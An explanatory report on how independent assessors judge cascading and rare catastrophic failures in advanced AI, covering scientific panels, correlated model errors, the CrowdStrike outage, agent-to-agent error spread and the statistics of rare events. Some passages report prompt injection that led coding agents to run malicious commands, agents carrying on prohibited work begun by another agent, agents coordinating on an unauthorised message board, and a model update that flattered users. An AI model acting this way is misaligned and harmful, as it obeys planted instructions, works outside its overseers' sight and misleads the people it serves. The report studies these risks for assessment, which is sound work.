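# Independent assessment of cascading and rare catastrophic failures in advanced AI

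## What are cascading failures and rare catastrophes, and who assesses them independently?

Independent assessors of AI are people outside the AI companies who judge how much harm the companies' systems could do. They can study past cases of many harms, such as fraud and cyberattacks, but the hardest part of their job is assessing accidents without precedent. Suppose that a bank, its software supplier and its cloud provider each run AI programs that write, check and install code. The supplier's program writes an update with a subtle error, and the bank's program approves the update because it passes the usual tests. Payments slow down, so the cloud provider's program moves the traffic to other machines, which run the same update. Payments then stop across the country. This accident is hypothetical, so assessors have no past cases from which to estimate its probability, and testing any one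 of the three programs could reveal no fault.

The programs in this example are AI agents. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by forty scientists and experts, defines an agent as a computer system that "can plan and autonomously act towards achieving goals" with the tools it has. A household agent told to book a weekend in Lisbon would search for flights, compare hotels and pay.

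An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word a little more broadly, for any systematic assessment of a system's performance, capabilities, weaknesses or effects, before or after release. Evaluating one system is like giving a driving test, which shows the examiner whether one driver can park but very little about motorway pile-ups.

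A cascading failure is a chain of failures in which each one causes the next or makes it more likely, so that the total harm far exceeds the first fault. For example, one driver brakes too hard on ice and forty cars end up in a pile-up. In a common-cause failure, several components or safeguards fail together because they share a weakness, and none of them triggers the others. If someone sets two alarm clocks for an early flight and plugs both into one socket, a power cut will stop both. The two kinds of failure need different remedies. More distance between cars prevents pile-ups, but the alarm clocks will fail together wherever they are placed unless one has a battery.

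Real accidents can combine the two. Bengio and colleagues warn that a few AI models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a fault in one model can affect all of these fields. They describe the fault as "propagating", but by the definitions above it is a common-cause failure, because the fault affects a hospital's software and a bank's directly. A cascade begins only if the bank's failure then causes something else to fail. They add that models from different developers may share weaknesses, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. Buying from two suppliers may therefore protect a customer less than it appears to.

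A rare catastrophe, or tail event, has a very low yearly probability and does very large harm. For a household, an example is a house fire. Most households never have one, but a single fire can cost more than all their other repairs combined. Insurers can still price this risk because they have data on millions of houses. The worry about AI is a rare catastrophe that is also a cascade, though most cascades stay small and some rare catastrophes, such as asteroid strikes, are not cascades.

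### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of how small failures combine into disasters. He argued that technologies with both complex interactions and tight coupling will produce major accidents however hard their operators try to prevent them. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot understand at the time. Coupling is tight when steps follow each other so quickly, and with so little slack, that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent to the system, not because they are frequent.

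This kind of accident requires both tight coupling and unplanned interactions. A dam is tightly coupled, and a breach floods the valley at once, but engineers can foresee fairly well how a dam will fail. A university has many unplanned interactions, but they rarely end in disaster because there is time to fix a problem in one department before it affects others. Perrow's standard example of a system with both properties was the nuclear power station.

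AI agents that work through shared software can also have both. Conventional programs mostly exchange data in fixed formats. An agent built on a language model reads free text, and anything it reads may change what it does next. The United Nations panel cites a finding that attackers who hid instructions in documentation or code repositories got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. Those were deliberate attacks, but an honest error can spread the same way if one agent leaves a mistaken note in a shared file and another acts on it. As for coupling, agents act at machine speed, and much of their commercial appeal is that they need little supervision. Bengio and colleagues say agents pose heightened risks because people have less opportunity to intervene before a failure does harm.

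Neither condition is fixed. A company can loosen the coupling by having a person approve every payment, or by holding each update for a day before it spreads, though this slows the system down. Scholars have also long argued about how far Perrow was right. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers, which look complex and tightly coupled, and found organisations that had nonetheless avoided catastrophe. Perrow's supporters can reply that safety devices add parts, and therefore interactions. The argument is hard to settle because the theory doesn't include an accident rate, so a long period without accidents is consistent with either view. Perrow's conditions can help an assessor of AI decide where to look for failures, but not estimate how likely those failures are.

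### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

In finance, "systemic risk" is the danger that a whole system breaks down, as when one bank's default leaves its lenders unable to pay their own debts. Readers who know the term from finance will expect it to cover this kind of failure.

The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, those that can perform a wide variety of tasks. If such a model gave one person the missing steps for a biological weapon, the risk would be systemic under the Act even though no failure had cascaded. A chain of failures among many weak, specialised programs could wreck a payment network and still fall outside the Act's definition.

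Bengio and colleagues note that they use "systemic risk" differently from the Act. They mean risks from the widespread use of AI across society, and they give two examples, labour markets and human autonomy. The United Nations panel's usage is closer to the bankers', since it applies the phrase to miscoordination, conflict and collusion among interacting agents. A chapter on systemic risk in an AI report may therefore omit chains of failure entirely.

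### Who does the assessing

Scientific panels review others' published work and write long reports for governments on what the evidence supports and where experts disagree. The two main examples are the International AI Safety Report and the United Nations panel.

Expert surveys and forecasting exercises produce probabilities. In the Delphi method, for instance, a group of specialists answers a series of questionnaires and moves towards a consensus. Bengio and colleagues used forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation in AI capabilities to faster progress.

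Outside evaluators with company access test models directly, sometimes before release, and may read internal documents or interview staff. They judge particular systems at a particular date. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, has done such evaluations at four companies.

Formal risk models come from engineering. In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts break an accident into smaller events, give each event a probability and combine the results. They can work backward from the accident using a fault tree or forward from the first fault using an event tree. This gives them an estimate of how likely the accident is and a map of the ways it could happen. Analysts use a related method, systems-theoretic process analysis, to look for hazards in the interactions between parts, including parts that work correctly. Bengio and colleagues list both methods among the tools for AI, but caution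 that the field is young and that not every method will suit every developer.

These groups rely on each other's work. Forecasters read evaluators' results, risk modellers use experts' probabilities where they have no data, and panels summarise all of it. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If evaluators have tested only single agents, everyone who relies on their results has the same gap in their evidence, which amounts to a common-cause failure in the assessment. The United Nations panel says that evaluations of single agents cannot detect the risks that emerge among many. It wants evaluators to test the whole deployed system, with its tools, environment and users.

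### The two scientific panels

The International AI Safety Report originated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, where governments asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of its advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed. The second edition came out in February 2026.

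The United Nations panel is newer and has a wider remit. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of August 2025, created a 40-member panel to report annually on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Members serve three-year terms. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations, and the Assembly appointed 19 women and 21 men in February 2026. In March the members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. They published a preliminary report on 1 July, after about three months of work, and a brief in September. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

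The resolution limits the panel to non-military matters, so its work does not cover failures among military AI systems, where tight coupling could be most dangerous.

### What "independent" can mean

An assessor's independence depends on who pays, what the assessor is allowed to see, and whether the assessor can publish without permission. An assessor may be independent in some of these ways but not others. For example, a university researcher who takes no company money and publishes freely may have seen only the public product. A contractor with access to training records may be paid by the company and bound by an agreement that lets it remove passages from the contractor's report.

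Both panels are fairly independent in their funding and in what they publish. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund supported the United Nations panel. Under the UN General Assembly's rules, members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests throughout their terms, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The United Nations does not review or approve the findings. The secretariat of the International AI Safety Report is run jointly by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers, but the writers had full discretion over the text. They marked with an asterisk every reference that comes from a for-profit AI company or mainly from its staff.

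The choice of members for the United Nations panel drew objections. The Inquirer reported that a US official complained of "the nontransparent way" they were selected. Secretary-General António Guterres said that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office had independently reviewed the candidates. All three belong to the UN system and supply staff to the panel's secretariat, so their review does not settle the complaint. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Neither objection concerns an error in what the panel later wrote.

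The United Nations panel's access to information is weaker than its freedom to publish, which is of little use on matters it has not seen. Nothing in the resolution lets the panel demand records from a company. The panel itself observes that the companies under evaluation largely design the evaluation methods, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

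The two panels are also not independent of each other. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, both members of the United Nations panel, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, which the panel cites repeatedly. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate opinions would be.

### The evidence dilemma

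They agree that the governments they advise face a problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change within months, while evidence about their harms takes longer to collect and check. Governments that act early may entrench useless or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. The United Nations panel puts more weight on the danger of waiting, because the evidence might arrive too late to use.

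The authors of the International AI Safety Report were not asked to resolve the dilemma.

The writers' task was to synthesise research published before December 2025 on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, without making policy recommendations. The government nominees on the advisory panel gave only technical feedback. The writers also narrowed the scope from the 2025 edition, leaving bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to others.

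A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, systems can complete tasks three to eight times as long by the next edition.

When the United Nations panel released its report, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as capabilities increase. News coverage featured the remark prominently, as in The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). The remark would be equally true if the chance of catastrophe were one in ten or one in ten million, so it can't be read as an estimate of the risk.

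The dilemma is harder for rare catastrophes than for ordinary harms. Investigators can learn more about AI-assisted fraud by waiting, because cases accumulate and can be compared. But when an accident may happen only once, waiting brings either the accident itself or more years without one, which could mean that the system is safe or that it has been lucky. Any warning before the accident has to come from near misses, tests that put many agents together, or an understanding of how one failure leads to the next.

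## How can one AI failure spread through a whole system?

A failure in one AI system can reach many others by six main routes. Many organisations may rely on one model, different models may make the same mistakes, and separate systems may run on the same software or cloud service. Agents may pass errors to other agents, and automated systems may react to each other faster than people can follow. People may also lose the skill to take over when automated systems stop, which rarely starts a failure but makes other failures last longer. Shared models and software mostly produce common-cause failures, while messages between agents and fast feedback produce cascades.

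### Many users of one model

If a hundred banks use one model to assess loan applicants, they all share its blind spots. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the example of a leading language model whose systematic bias would distort hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. The banks couldn't find the fault by comparing results, because they would all get the same answer.

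A mild version happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI released it after good results in automated tests and a trial with a small share of users, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. The fault spread to everyone because they relied on the same model, but this also made the repair quick, since one company could restore the old version.

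### Different models with the same mistakes

Buying a second model from another company helps only if the two fail on different occasions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models on the 349-model leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the 71-model leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

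Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A careful buyer who chose accurate models from different companies could therefore still end up with models that make similar errors.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés, then simulated employers who each interviewed a quarter of the applicants for the same job. If 20 employers picked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer instead picked the applicants rated highest by a randomly chosen model, about 20% got no interviews, though some of them may not have been suitable for any employer.

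Two good models may give the same wrong answer without having much else in common, because some questions are hard and some wrong answers are tempting. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested part of this explanation using 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each already answered by 100 people. Nine models from seven developers were all wrong on 51 of the questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Difficulty, measured by how much the people disagreed, explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of nine independent voters.

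Kohli expresses the overlap as a number of effective votes. If n models have an average correlation r between their errors, they are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are worth 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation can't raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

A majority vote of several models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% while the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 frontier models and found that on open-ended mathematics, coding and science questions, all of them failed together 2.5 to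 8.3 times as often as expected from the pairwise correlations. On multiple-choice questions, at least one model was almost always right, perhaps partly by luck.

Combining models from different developers reduces shared errors less than the drop in error correlation suggests. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) paired 15 open models and used their internal activity to tell which claims they accepted. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But both models in a mixed pair accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, against 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another way of reading the models, the mixed pairs did slightly worse.

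How often two checkers accept the same false claim depends on their accuracy as well as the correlation between their errors. If each accepts a fraction p of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). For example, if each accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering each checker's error rate to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%. Making checkers more accurate may therefore protect a company more than making them more different from each other.

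### Shared software: the CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a small file to the Windows computers that ran Falcon, its program for detecting intruders. Falcon runs in the innermost part of Windows, where attackers can't easily switch it off but where an error in it can crash the whole machine. The file used a template with 21 fields, while the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, earlier files had allowed any value in the last field, so the mismatch had caused no problems. The new file made Falcon try to read the missing value, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking program had approved the file because it, like the template, was written for 21 values.

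The company released the file to all customers at once and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to large organisations that other people depend on.

Up to this point the outage was a common-cause failure, since no computer had crashed another. The cascade came afterwards, as airlines cancelled about 5,000 flights that day, hospitals postponed operations, and many family doctors in England lost access to patient records. Some emergency call centres in the United States stopped working, and the broadcaster Sky News went off the air. Repairs were slow because the computers restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again. Technicians had to start many of them by hand and delete the file, and they first needed a recovery key for encrypted machines, which some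 companies had stored on servers that had also crashed.

Most American airlines recovered within a few days, but Delta took longer. Its program for assigning crews couldn't keep up with the backlog of changes, so Delta had planes without crews even after its computers were running again. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put the cost at $500 million. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had $5.4 billion in direct losses.

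The fault was in ordinary software, but an AI company that updates a model for all its customers at once exposes them to the same kind of risk.

### Errors passed from agent to agent

In a chain of AI agents, each agent typically receives the original task and everything the earlier agents wrote. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models chains this way. A later agent may correct an early mistake or treat it as fact. Suppose one agent misreads the date in a contract. A second calculates a late fee from that date, and a third writes a well-argued letter demanding the wrong amount.

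Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted errors in six arrangements of agents, including chains, votes and debates. They measured how much each agent weakened or strengthened an error, then combined the measurements according to which agent read which. When they used this to rank the conditions by how far errors would spread, the ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual one, where 1 would be a perfect match. A statistical model that skipped the steps in between reached only 0.47. Spread is therefore fairly predictable when researchers know all the connections, as they did here, but nobody has a map of the connections between agents that belong to different companies and meet on the open internet.

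*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that errors are easier to predict from the receiving agent and its exchanges with other agents than from the receiving agent alone. Tracking risk over several steps improved prediction by only 0.03 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Some researchers use an "error amplification factor" instead. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines it both as a team's error rate divided by a single agent's and as the extra computation caused by poor coordination. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centrally coordinated ones, without specifying which definition it uses. If these are ratios of error rates, the single agent must have failed less than 6% of the time, because a team's error rate can't exceed 100%. Independent agents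 also don't read each other's work, so their higher factor would come from a lack of checking rather than from errors spreading between them.

Agents can spread harmful behaviour as well as false information. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 scenarios, prompted by an incident that year in which OpenAI agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Four models did prohibited harm in 0–5% of normal tasks. When they took over prohibited work that another agent had begun, they did harm in 40–95% of cases, more often than when a user asked for the same thing directly. The researchers planted the unsafe work, so the result doesn't show how often agents would start it themselves. But an evaluator who gave these models only normal tasks would have rated them safe.

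### Fast feedback between automated systems

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two sellers on Amazon asking extraordinary prices for *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on fly development. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, apparently to undercut it slightly. The second seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, perhaps because that seller had no copy and would have had to buy one. Each round of repricing raised both prices by about 27%, and they reached $23.7 million before anyone intervened. Each program followed a sensible rule, and testing either one alone would have revealed nothing wrong.

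In financial markets, falling prices can cause trading programs to sell, which lowers prices further, as in the Flash Crash of 2010. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes such a cascade as many traders selling together while buyers withdraw. Correlated errors would make this worse, since trading agents that misread the same news in the same way would all sell at once.

### Loss of the skill to take over

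People are often the last safeguard, but they may get worse at a task that machines usually do for them. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed experienced doctors at four Polish clinics who had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, they found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

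During the July 2024 outage, staff could still write boarding passes and patient notes by hand. If an AI service fails after years of reliable operation, fewer people may remember how to work without it, and that shortage would affect every customer at once.

### The arithmetic of spread

Epidemiologists describe how a disease spreads with a number called R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. For AI, R can stand for the average number of further failures that each failure triggers. If R is 0.5, one failure triggers half a failure on average, that half triggers a quarter, and so on. The expected total, including the first failure, is

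1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R), for R below 1.

This gives 2 failures at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. Small errors in R therefore matter most when R is near 1:

| Estimated R | Expected total failures | Expected total if R is really 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 20 | no finite total |

An assessor could easily misestimate R by 0.05. If failures trigger one another at random and the true R is 0.9, the assessor would have to trace the consequences of about 1,400 failures to estimate R to within 0.05.

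When R is above 1, a cascade may grow until few systems remain to be affected, or it may die out by chance. If R is 1.1 and failures trigger one another at random, about 82% of cascades stop by themselves. An operator would then see four small incidents in a row nearly half the time, and could easily conclude that cascades always stay small.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* gives a formula for how harmful instructions spread among agents: R is the number of agents that read each message, multiplied by the chance that a reader both follows it and passes it on. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) ran an experiment on the same principle in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*. They gave a false claim to one of six copies of a model and counted how many of its neighbours adopted the claim, over 36 tasks. On average, 0.67 neighbours adopted it when each agent had two links,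 1.33 with four links and 1.67 with five.

The chance that a neighbour adopted the claim stayed at one third throughout, so the extra links alone pushed R past 1. The researchers had in effect fixed this chance by telling the agents how reliable each source was. The experiment therefore confirms how links affect R, but does not show how gullible agents are in ordinary use. Six agents are also too few for a large cascade. Even with five links, only a third of the other agents adopted the claim.

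R doesn't always rise with more links. Niu and colleagues show that adding readers makes no difference in their model if each agent has a fixed amount of influence to divide among them. On a forum that every agent reads in full, however, each new member adds a reader to every post. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* examines a simulated trading forum in which even the most resistant model would pass R = 1 with more than ten agents.

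Testing one system alone therefore can't measure R, because it may show how readily an agent accepts a bad message but not how many other agents will read what it writes next. Wu and colleagues make the same point about their own results and say that R has to be estimated for each deployment.

Testing each group of agents separately isn't enough. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) shows why in a worked example with invented numbers. Each compromised agent compromises an average of 0.75 others in group A and 0.45 in group B. Both groups look safe on their own because these figures are below 1. Once the groups are linked, each compromised agent in A also compromises 0.40 agents in B, and each one in B compromises 0.55 in A. One compromised agent in A then leads to 1.15 new cases in the next round, 1.26 in the one after and 1.38 in the one after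 that. The combined R, the factor by which new cases grow each round in the long run, is 1.09.

An average can also hide large differences between agents. In the simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a few agents caused most of the infections, and the top three directly infected 19, 16 and 12 others. An assessor who sampled only agents that infected few others would greatly underestimate R. R later fell below 1 as fewer uninfected agents remained, so a measurement taken late in an outbreak would also understate the risk.

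### Sudden and accumulative catastrophe

Most accounts of AI catastrophe describe a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis and proposes a second, accumulative hypothesis. In the accumulative case, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until an event it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but significant in total.

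In a thought experiment set in 2040, fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, surveillance has destroyed trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. The scenario illustrates how such a collapse could happen, but it rests on assumptions and does not show that a collapse is likely.

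The accumulative hypothesis is hard to test because almost any series of bad events would fit it. Kasirzadeh also leaves open how to set the threshold beyond which society can't recover. Societies repair themselves between shocks, so the hypothesis holds only if damage outpaces the repairs.

R helps explain why gradual damage could matter so much. Suppose that companies cut spare capacity and lose experienced staff until R rises from 0.5 to 0.95. The first failures are no more frequent than before, but each now leads to 20 failures in total instead of 2. Investigators who looked only at the trigger would find an ordinary failure. Tests of a model's dangerous capabilities wouldn't detect this change either, because it happens in the organisations around the model.

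### Classes of systemic risk

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin, sort 17 risks into seven classes:

| Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Communication | Agents exchange too little, or exchange so much that nobody can follow it |
| Start-up | An early mistake spreads and becomes permanent |
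| Limit | Agents settle into a stable but harmful pattern, such as all copying each other |
| Exit | Agents stop trusting the system and leave it |
| Coalition-building | Groups of agents work against the rest, for instance by keeping prices high |
| Resource management | Agents overuse a shared resource or divide it unfairly |
| Complexification | Simple risks combine, or safe parts form an unsafe whole |

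Darius and colleagues derived these classes from earlier literature and from two scenarios, an electricity grid and a welfare system run by many agents. In the welfare scenario, one office's program wrongly labels a claimant "high-risk" and other offices' programs adopt the label. The scenario draws on real scandals over automated decisions, including Australia's Robodebt scheme, but the network of agents is imaginary. The study therefore shows by argument that such failures could occur, and doesn't measure how often they do. Darius and colleagues also say that their list of affected fields is incomplete and that they haven't studied prevention.

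*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) also relies on argument. Chin asks, among other things, whether a risk involves one agent or several and whether it follows a straight path from cause to harm. A terrorist using a model to make a biological weapon is a single-agent risk with a straight path. Traditional risk management suits straight paths, but for paths with feedback or cascades, Chin recommends methods that examine the interactions, such as systems-theoretic process analysis.

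Hacker and colleagues distinguish four levels at which AI can create systemic risk. At the single-model level, many users depend on one model. At the multi-model level, several models fail together. At the third level, a model is part of a large platform, as when Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X. At the fourth, a model is part of an institution, as when police forces use predictions that repeat past bias. The scheme is conceptual, though some of the examples are real.

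They use the scheme to criticise the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. That threshold can miss small models used in critical infrastructure and include large ones that few people depend on.

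## Why does a clean record say so little about rare disasters?

A long record without accidents is good evidence about common failures but weak evidence about rare ones. Even a long record contains too few trials to expect a rare event to appear, and a handful of events may cause most of the harm. The system also keeps changing, so its past record may not apply to the current version. The worst disasters would leave nobody to record them, though philosophers disagree about whether this distorts the evidence. Assessors can calculate the risk instead of counting accidents, but the calculation may be wrong.

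### Too few trials

Suppose that an AI agent has completed n tasks without a disaster, and that each task has the same small probability p of causing one. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually exclude values of p so high that the record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound of

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After a million clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 per million. If customers then run the agent a billion times a day, that rate means 3,000 disasters a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone can't show it.

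The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the million runs are 1,000 tasks repeated 1,000 times each, and all repetitions of a task succeed or fail together, the company has only 1,000 independent trials and the upper bound is 3 per thousand.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Safer cars are even harder to assess, because they produce fewer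 deaths to count.

Waymo's taxis had covered 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026, as Loupia (2026) reported in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. That nearly reaches the RAND figure, which assumes no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Common events are much easier to measure than rare ones. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Over that distance, Waymo's cars had about 64 crashes and human drivers would have had about 200, a difference too large to be luck. But at the death rate in the RAND report, human drivers would have a 58% chance of covering 50 million miles without a death.

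Software engineers had run into the same limit decades earlier. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether testing could show that software meets such a target. They calculated that if an observer with no prior view of a program sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 but only a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failing, which would take one machine about 114,000 years.

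The target is less strict than it sounds, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. Engineers who have good reasons to trust a program can test it less. But Littlewood and Strigini found that 1,000 hours of testing can justify expecting a million hours without failure only if the engineer, in effect, already expected them before the tests.

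Fixing the faults found in testing doesn't remove the problem, because testers tend to find the frequent ones first. In one command and control system, testers had to increase total testing time from about 6,400 units to 74,400 to raise the average time between failures from 289 units to 1,054. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

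Nuclear regulators set risk limits too low for any operating record to confirm. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American operators must show the risk of a large radioactive release is below one in a million per reactor-year. By the 3/n rule, confirming this from the record would take 3 million clean reactor-years, or 7,500 years for a fleet of 400 reactors, so operators have to calculate the risk instead.

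A million runs of one agent may not count as a million trials for cascades. A cascade across an economy involves many systems failing together, so the relevant trial may be a year in which all of them operate. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and four years of widespread use without an economy-wide cascade rule out only a yearly probability above 53%. At 53%, four years without one would still happen 5% of the time. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, but they need evidence other than the record to support that view.

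### A few events that cause most of the harm

Counting failures treats them all alike, although some do far more damage than others. Losses from disasters are often heavy-tailed, which means a few extreme events account for most of the total. Differences in size hardly matter for some other quantities, such as height, where the tallest 1% of adults account for only slightly more than 1% of everyone's combined height.

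Analysts often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution, in which losses become rarer with size at a steady rate set by an exponent. With an exponent of 1.1, losses above $10 million are about 12.6 times as rare as losses above $1 million, and losses above $100 million are rarer again by the same factor. Size grows almost as fast as frequency falls, so the rare large losses make up most of the total.

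Suppose that every AI failure in some industry costs at least $1 million, half cost less than $1.9 million, and the average is $11 million. The worst 1% cost more than $66 million each and account for about 66% of the total loss. A record of 50 failures has a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of including none of the worst 1%. An assessor whose record includes none would typically calculate an average loss of about $3.8 million, roughly a third of the true figure.

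A longer record helps only slowly. The assessor would need to see about 300 failures for a 95% chance that at least one is from the worst 1%. Even then, losses are just as unevenly distributed within that 1%, with the worst one in 10,000 of all failures accounting for about 43% of the total loss.

Nobody knows the right exponent for AI, and its value makes a large difference. With an exponent of 2, the worst 1% of events account for 10% of the loss, and with an exponent of 3 they account for less than 5%. At 1 or below, the average is infinite, so an average calculated from a record never converges, however long the record gets. Real losses have some upper limit, but it may be far above any loss in the record.

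In theory, the sizes of cascades should have heavy tails. If each failure randomly triggers an average of R further failures, and R is 0.9, the average cascade contains ten failures, but more than half stop after one or two. As R approaches 1, cascade sizes come to resemble a Pareto distribution with an exponent of only 0.5, up to a cut-off that keeps increasing.

Insurers often model yearly losses by combining the number of events with the size of each. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (*Dark Speculation*, 2025) use this model as a starting point for AI risk. In its simplest version, losses follow an exponential distribution, so the largest 1% of losses make up only about 6% of the total. An insurer who chose that version for convenience when losses were actually heavy-tailed would set aside far too little money. Carpenter and colleagues then use a more general model, but point out that any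 such model needs a distribution of losses, which analysts can't specify without knowing what could go wrong.

### Old records of changed systems

The 3/n rule also assumes that the system and its use stay the same. In a December 2025 mailing-list exchange quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), Strigini defended the RAND argument as sound, but only for an unchanging car in unchanging conditions. Waymo has updated its software and entered new cities during its 271 million miles, so the total combines the records of several systems.

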